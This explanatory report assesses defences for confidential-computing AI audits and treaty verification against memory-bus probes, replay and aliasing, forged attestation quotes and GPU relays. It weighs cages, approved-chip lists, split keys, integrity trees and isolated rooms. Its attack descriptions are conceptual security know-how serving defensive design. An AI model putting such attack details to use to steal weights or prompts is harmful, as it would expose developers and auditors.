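The most direct way to stop someone from probing the memory bus is to restrict physical access to the server. The developer and the auditor can put the server in a locked cage, check the memory sockets together for interposers, seal the case, and watch the cameras until the session ends. This protects both sides, needs no new technology, and mainly requires staff time and travel.

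Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends similar precautions for agreements between rival states. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya doubts that anybody will soon build hardware that fully resists tampering by a highly capable attacker, and therefore wants cameras, sensors or vetted guards around the hardware.

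The guards don't have to make an attack impossible. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography, meaning one who cheats only if the risk of getting caught is low enough. If G is the gain from cheating, F the cost of getting caught and d the chance of detection, this adversary stays honest when

d × F > G

Suppose stealing a model would bring a cloud company $200 million, and getting caught would cost it $10 billion in lost business. The company should then expect to lose money on the theft if the chance of detection is above 2%. A passive probe leaves no trace in memory, so without cameras and inspections that chance could be close to zero. The risk of detection would also do little to deter a government that would lose almost nothing if the theft came to light.

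If one party holds the keys to the cage and the other holds the administrator password, neither can carry out TEE.fail alone. But whoever has the password can still use software attacks, which the cage does not prevent, such as reading the auditor's prompts with TDXRay. The parties therefore also need to agree on the hypervisor and check that the server is running it.

### Location checks and lists of approved chips

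A thief can attack a server at home, steal its attestation key, and send the developer a forged quote without going near the cage. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing the individual processors known to be in secure places and refusing to send secrets to any others.

On a TDX machine, the key server can check the processor's Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), the number in Intel's certificate that reveals a forgery made with another chip's key, against a list of approved PPIDs. An audit needs only one or two entries on that list, so this measure takes almost no effort.

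Someone still has to establish that the listed chip is in the right building. According to Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, Google Cloud previously gave TDX customers no signed proof of location, but now has a public registry where anyone can look up a machine's PPID to see whether it belongs to Google.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) would let any hosting company offer a similar check. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains the procedure. The hosting company records the permanent number of every processor it buys. Each server also generates a resettable number when it first starts, and an Intel-signed manifest links the two numbers. The company then signs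 a statement that it owns the server with that resettable number. If it sells the server, it resets the number, and the old statement no longer applies.

POE isn't ready for use everywhere. When an engineer at Ritual wrote *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel had not released the tools and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. However, AMD's VLEK signatures already show which cloud company a machine belongs to.

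Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, is planning a registry that links hardware numbers to the facilities where the machines run. According to zkVerify (2025), one of its members, several members check and sign each entry. The hosting company doesn't need to sign anything. Ritual's engineer found that only the first of three planned levels was working, and objected that it doesn't scale because people have to verify each processor themselves. That is a serious problem for a blockchain with thousands of machines, but not for an audit on two servers.

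A more ambitious scheme also checks the host's software. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records the software a server loads as it starts. Their scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), works like this on a server that one customer rents whole:

1. The TPM records hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the other host software.
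2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match the approved values. A certificate from the cloud company vouches for the TPM.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its own quote.
4. The recipient sends fresh random numbers, gets a signed statement from both the TPM and the enclave, and checks that the two belong together.

If an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and gets a TPM signature from a cloud server, the check fails because the virtual machine's quote contains the hash of a different TPM key. DCEA also lets the developer and auditor agree on the hypervisor, which would rule out attacks that depend on a modified one. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's TDX servers. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measuring software after launch.

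DCEA seems weaker against a stolen attestation key. A thief with the key can forge quotes containing any hash, including the hash of a TPM key on a rented cloud server. The developer should therefore also check the processor's number.

All of these checks rely on whoever guards the building. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that would lose more from an attack than it could gain. That fairly describes a cloud company that hosts other firms' audits, but in the Gemini pilot the data centre belonged to Google, the developer. Proof that the machine was there would not have reassured an auditor who wanted to hide its prompts from Google.

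### Splitting the key and limiting it to one session

The developer can split the key to the weights so that no single server or administrator can release it. The simplest method chooses a random number K₁ as long as the key K and computes

K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

For example, if K is 1011 and K₁ is 0110, then K₂ is 1101. Neither share alone reveals anything about K, but the enclave can recover K by computing K₁ ⊕ K₂. The developer keeps one share and gives the other to somebody outside the cloud company. This requires a second key server or a second person, and adds some delay at the start of the session.

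Splitting the decryption key between two holders protects the developer from an intruder who takes over one administrator account. But if both holders run the same check, a forged attestation quote that fools one will also fool the other, so the second holder should check something different. For example, a member of the developer's staff could stand beside the machine, confirm that it is the one the parties inspected, and only then release the second share of the key.

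It also matters who runs the service that checks the quotes. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, distinguishes the company that owns the service's hardware, the organisation that runs the service, and the customer that sets the rules. The organisation running the service has to trust the hardware's owner unless the service is also in an enclave. If one cloud company owns the hardware behind both key servers, splitting the key achieves much less.

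In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system that releases keys to one instance of a virtual machine. Its key service checks the reports from the processor and the GPU, then marks that machine as attested. Software inside the virtual machine then hashes the AI program and sends its own signed report, and the service gives the keys only to a program with the right hash. People who manage a cloud cluster can often open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine, but in ENCLAVEX they would find no keys there, and the system stops them from copying the program's memory.

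The extra checks caused no measurable slowdown while the model was running, but confidential mode itself slowed it substantially. On an H200 running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the throughput overhead was 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. Tinfoil reported only 5% to 7% for ordinary prompts on a far larger model. A small model finishes each step quickly, so fixed delays between the processor and GPU probably take up a larger share of its time.

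Schambach and colleagues claim that their system withstands an attacker who probes memory, but it runs on TDX and SEV-SNP, whose makers exclude that attacker from their threat models. Releasing keys carefully doesn't fix weaknesses in the enclave that receives them.

Limiting key release to one session also helps the developer detect theft. If a thief's forged quote arrives first, the key server refuses the genuine enclave, and the developer learns of the theft at once. That is still too late if the thief also has the encrypted weights. The developer can prevent this by storing the encrypted file only on offline disks at the audit site, so that a thief elsewhere can't get the file to decrypt it.

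### Software that masks repeated ciphertexts

The WireTap researchers suggest adding unpredictable data to each 16-byte block. For example, a program could put 8 bytes of data and 8 random bytes in each block, and change the random bytes at every write. A block holding a variable with 16 possible values would then have 16 × 2⁶⁴ possible contents, far too many for an attacker's dictionary.

The random bytes don't help if the program writes a table once and later reads a single entry. The entry and its random bytes haven't changed since the attacker recorded the ciphertext, so the ciphertext is the same. To prevent this, the program also has to read the whole table at every lookup, as constant-time code does, and store the selected entry with new random bytes.

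Masking protects the developer's decryption key and the parts of the auditor's prompts that an attacker could guess. It at least doubles the memory used by the variables it covers and adds instructions to every access to them. This overhead is acceptable for keys and text. Weights need masking less because an attacker can't guess them.

The developer and auditor can add masking today, but only to code they control. TEE.fail took its key from Intel's provisioning enclave, which only Intel can rewrite, so even a perfectly masked audit program would depend on attestation keys that an attacker could steal from elsewhere. Masking also leaves memory addresses visible.

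### Intel's memory integrity option

In the integrity mode that Intel recommends against aliasing, the processor stores a keyed checksum with each line of encrypted memory. In simplified form,

M = MAC(address, C)

where C is the ciphertext and MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the processor's secret key. When the enclave reads the line, the processor computes the checksum again and compares it with M.

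In an attack like Battering RAM, the host copies a victim's old ciphertext and later writes it back through an ordinary address. The processor doesn't give that write the checksum that the enclave's line needs, so the enclave's next read fails. The checksum improves on Intel's one-bit marker, which could not distinguish one enclave's line from another's.

The checksum doesn't provide freshness, however. An interposer could divert the enclave's newest write to another location and leave the old ciphertext and checksum in place for the next read. Nobody has demonstrated this on a DDR5 server.

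The mode doesn't prevent ciphertext matching, because a passive probe alters no data and the encryption stays deterministic. The parties should switch it on where the server supports it, but they shouldn't rely on it to prevent key theft.

### Counters and an integrity tree

New server chips would have to bring back something like the first SGX's version numbers and tree to stop both matching and replay. In such a tree, eight version numbers share a line. Each line has a checksum, and its own version number is stored one level higher. The levels continue up to a few numbers inside the processor.

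Suppose a program writes P to a line whose version is 7. The processor then does the following:

1. It fetches the version number and checks it against the level above, continuing upwards until it reaches a number already inside the chip.
2. It raises the version to 8 and computes C = P ⊕ E(address, 8).
3. It computes a checksum from the address, the version and C, and writes the ciphertext and checksum to memory.
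4. Because the line of version numbers has changed, it raises that line's own version one level up and computes a new checksum, then repeats this to the top.

A later read goes like this:

1. The processor fetches C, its checksum and the version number, 8.
2. It verifies the version number against the levels above.
3. It computes the checksum again from the address, the version and C, and compares.
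4. It recovers the data as P = C ⊕ E(address, 8).

An attacker who restores the old ciphertext and checksum must also restore the old version, 7. That old version no longer agrees with the level above, so the attacker must restore that level too, and so on up the tree. The number at the top is inside the processor and has already changed, so the check fails. Matching ciphertexts also fails, because the next write uses version 9.

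Leaving out the tree and keeping only the counters would be dangerous. Suppose the processor writes P₁ with version 8, and the attacker then sets the stored version back to 7. The next write, P₂, also uses version 8. Combining the two ciphertexts cancels the encryption:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If the attacker knows or guesses one of the values, the other follows immediately.

The overhead grows with the amount of memory. One terabyte contains 2³⁴ lines of 64 bytes. With eight branches at each level, a tree needs 11 levels in ordinary memory, so in the worst case one read of data requires 11 more reads to verify its version. The processor usually finds some of those levels in its cache and can stop early. With 8 bytes for each version and 8 for each checksum, the extra storage is about 27% of the protected memory.

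For an audit, a chip maker could protect a small region of memory with an integrity tree and leave the rest with ordinary encryption and checksums. The first SGX chips protected up to 512 MB with such a tree, which is plenty for the attestation enclaves and the key to the weights. This would protect the keys TEE.fail steals, with much less overhead than a tree over all of memory.

Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that scales to large memories, and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Even a complete integrity tree would leave memory addresses visible, and Lee and colleagues used those addresses to recover text from the first version of SGX.

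### GPU reports bound to one virtual machine

The GPU relay in TEE.fail worked because the GPU's report didn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU was serving. At the start of a session, the GPU and the driver exchange messages to agree on their keys. Each side could include a hash H of those messages in its signed report, and the recipient would accept the pair only if

H(processor) = H(GPU)

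A GPU in another computer would have exchanged different messages, so its hash wouldn't match. This requires only one hash per session, but Nvidia would have to change what its GPUs sign, and key servers would need a standard specifying where to find the value. Standards bodies have begun to address GPUs. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, lists GPU evidence as a separate category.

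Until then, the developer can put the audit GPU's identity on its approved list and have a measured program inside the virtual machine request the report, as ENCLAVEX and Tinfoil do. An attacker would then need that exact GPU to carry out a relay.

Neither method protects against a stolen processor key. A thief could connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected computer, start a session with it, and forge a processor quote that contains the matching hash. Binding would mainly stop attackers who use a report from somebody else's GPU.

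### Tamper response and open roots of trust

Banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which can erase the keys if somebody opens the case. A tamper-responding enclosure would protect a whole server in the same way, by surrounding it with sensors or a fine mesh of wires. A break in the mesh would cut the power and wipe the keys. This would help a developer most at the auditor's site, where the developer can't choose the guards.

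A server with eight GPUs is much harder to enclose than a small module. It gives off several kilowatts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for a probe. Technicians also can't replace a faulty part without ending the session. Interruptions matter less in a two-week audit than in a commercial service, since after a false alarm the parties only have to load the model again. Cirrascale's self-erasing Gemini servers suggest that a simpler version is already practical, but the parties would have to test how well it detects a careful intruder.

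Some researchers want to protect the key inside the chip. Ritual's engineer describes work on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The signing component alone is a four-year project. The chip would also have to keep the key out of ordinary memory, because the TEE.fail attack worked without opening a chip.

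A root of trust is the small part of a chip that starts first, measures the software that follows, and holds the secret that attestation relies on. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for roots of trust, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Outside review might have caught AMD's use of an example key from a NIST publication years before Google's researchers did. Gloria Z notes that open designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks, but that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque.

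An open design doesn't prove what is in a particular chip. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change by altering a chip's dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. An open root of trust would reduce accidental flaws for both parties, but it would stop a memory probe only if the chip also signed its attestation quotes in its own memory. An update can't add an open root of trust to enclaves on existing servers.

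### Verification without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya's draft describes a way to verify a treaty on AI without a chip that both sides trust. One state, the prover, runs AI models, and another, the verifier, checks that they follow agreed rules. Network taps record what enters and leaves the prover's servers, but send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The prover keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching traffic to a small, isolated group of computers on its own site.

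At least three computers, from different supply chains, examine the data. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. The computers each repeat the AI computation and compare answers, and no result leaves unless the answers match. An attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way.

Simple optical parts control the connections. A data diode lets light travel in only one direction, so the verifier can send in a request without opening a way out. Results leave through equipment that the prover controls. This equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back to remove hidden signals, and delays messages to hide their timing. A glass fibre splitter sends a copy of the result back to the verifier's computer, which can confirm that the prover hasn't changed it. Both sides can inspect the optical parts because they contain no software.

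For an audit, the isolation would be more useful than the taps. Someone who breaks an enclave in an isolated room still has to get the weights out. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically push hidden radio, sound and power-line channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to zero. At one kilobit per second, leaking the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take about 266 years. The key could leak in a quarter of a second, but it is useless outside if the encrypted file stays in the room. Small secrets, such as the model's structure, could still escape, and guards have to stop people from carrying out a disk.

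The taps could help after the audit, when the auditor wants to know whether customers get the model it tested. If a fraction p of the developer's answers came from another model, the chance of catching at least one in n random checks would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the auditor would have a 95% chance of detecting a swap that affected 1% of answers. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers the developer produces.

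The design protects an auditor's tests less well. The developer, as the prover, can watch what the auditor sends in, and the developer's own computer processes the same data as the others. An auditor with secret tests would have to encrypt them on the way in and make sure that the developer's computer never left the room with its memory intact.

Cankaya's system has not been built, but the goal is to make it from parts already on sale, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya describes the draft's threat model as underdeveloped, and the design needs a network traffic filter in fixed-function hardware, which nobody has yet built. An audit could use the isolated room, the one-way link and the checked exit without waiting for the rest.

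### The smallest sufficient set for each site

The table compares the measures against four kinds of attack. "Forged quote" means one signed with a key stolen from a different machine.

| Measure | Passive memory probe | Aliasing and replay | Forged quote | Host software attacks | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded site, joint inspection | Blocks access | Blocks physical access | No | No | Now |
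| Approved-chip list | No | No | Yes | No | Now |
| DCEA | No | No | Partly | Yes, if they need a modified hypervisor | Prototype, Intel only |
| Split key, one session | No | No | Only if one holder checks the machine in person | No | Now |
| Masking software | Partly | No | No | Partly, on older AMD chips | Now |
| Intel's integrity mode | No | Mostly, but no freshness | No | No | Some Xeon chips |
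| Counters with a tree | Yes, except addresses | Yes | Makes keys harder to steal | No | New chips |
| GPU report binding | No | No | Stops relayed GPU reports only | No | New standard |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Yes, if it detects the intruder | Yes, if it detects the intruder | No | No | Custom-built |
| Open root of trust | Only if it signs on the chip | No | Makes keys harder to steal | Fewer firmware flaws | New chips |
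| Isolated room with a checked exit | Keeps weights inside | Keeps weights inside | No | Keeps weights inside | Parts available |

If the audit runs at the developer's own site, two measures are enough. The key server should release the key only to the named audit machine, and only if its firmware is current, and the audit program should limit what data leaves the enclave. Attacks on enclaves would then no longer give the developer a good reason to refuse the audit. A software flaw could still let the auditor's code escape its limits, and permitted results still carry some information about the weights. The auditor bears the larger remaining risk, because the developer could probe its own server. Joint inspection and cameras would reduce that risk.

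In a third-party cloud that already runs the model, the developer should add a dedicated server, a check that the chip belongs to that cloud company, and a second key share held outside the company. A cloud employee could still attack the enclave, but the ordinary servers running the model would be easier to attack. If the model has never been in that cloud, the risk is new, and the developer can reasonably ask for a guarded cage or an isolated room as well.

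The auditor's site needs the most hardening. With today's chips, the smallest sufficient set of measures is a jointly guarded and isolated room, an inspected server on the approved list, an agreed hypervisor, a checked exit, and a key share that the developer's representative releases on the spot. The encrypted weights have to stay in the room, and the parties have to wipe the machine before anyone removes it. This should be enough against a dishonest employee or a criminal group, but several guards could still conspire, and a government could seize the room. If such a government badly wants an unreleased model, no measure available now removes the developer's reason to refuse this site, so the audit should take place on the developer's premises.
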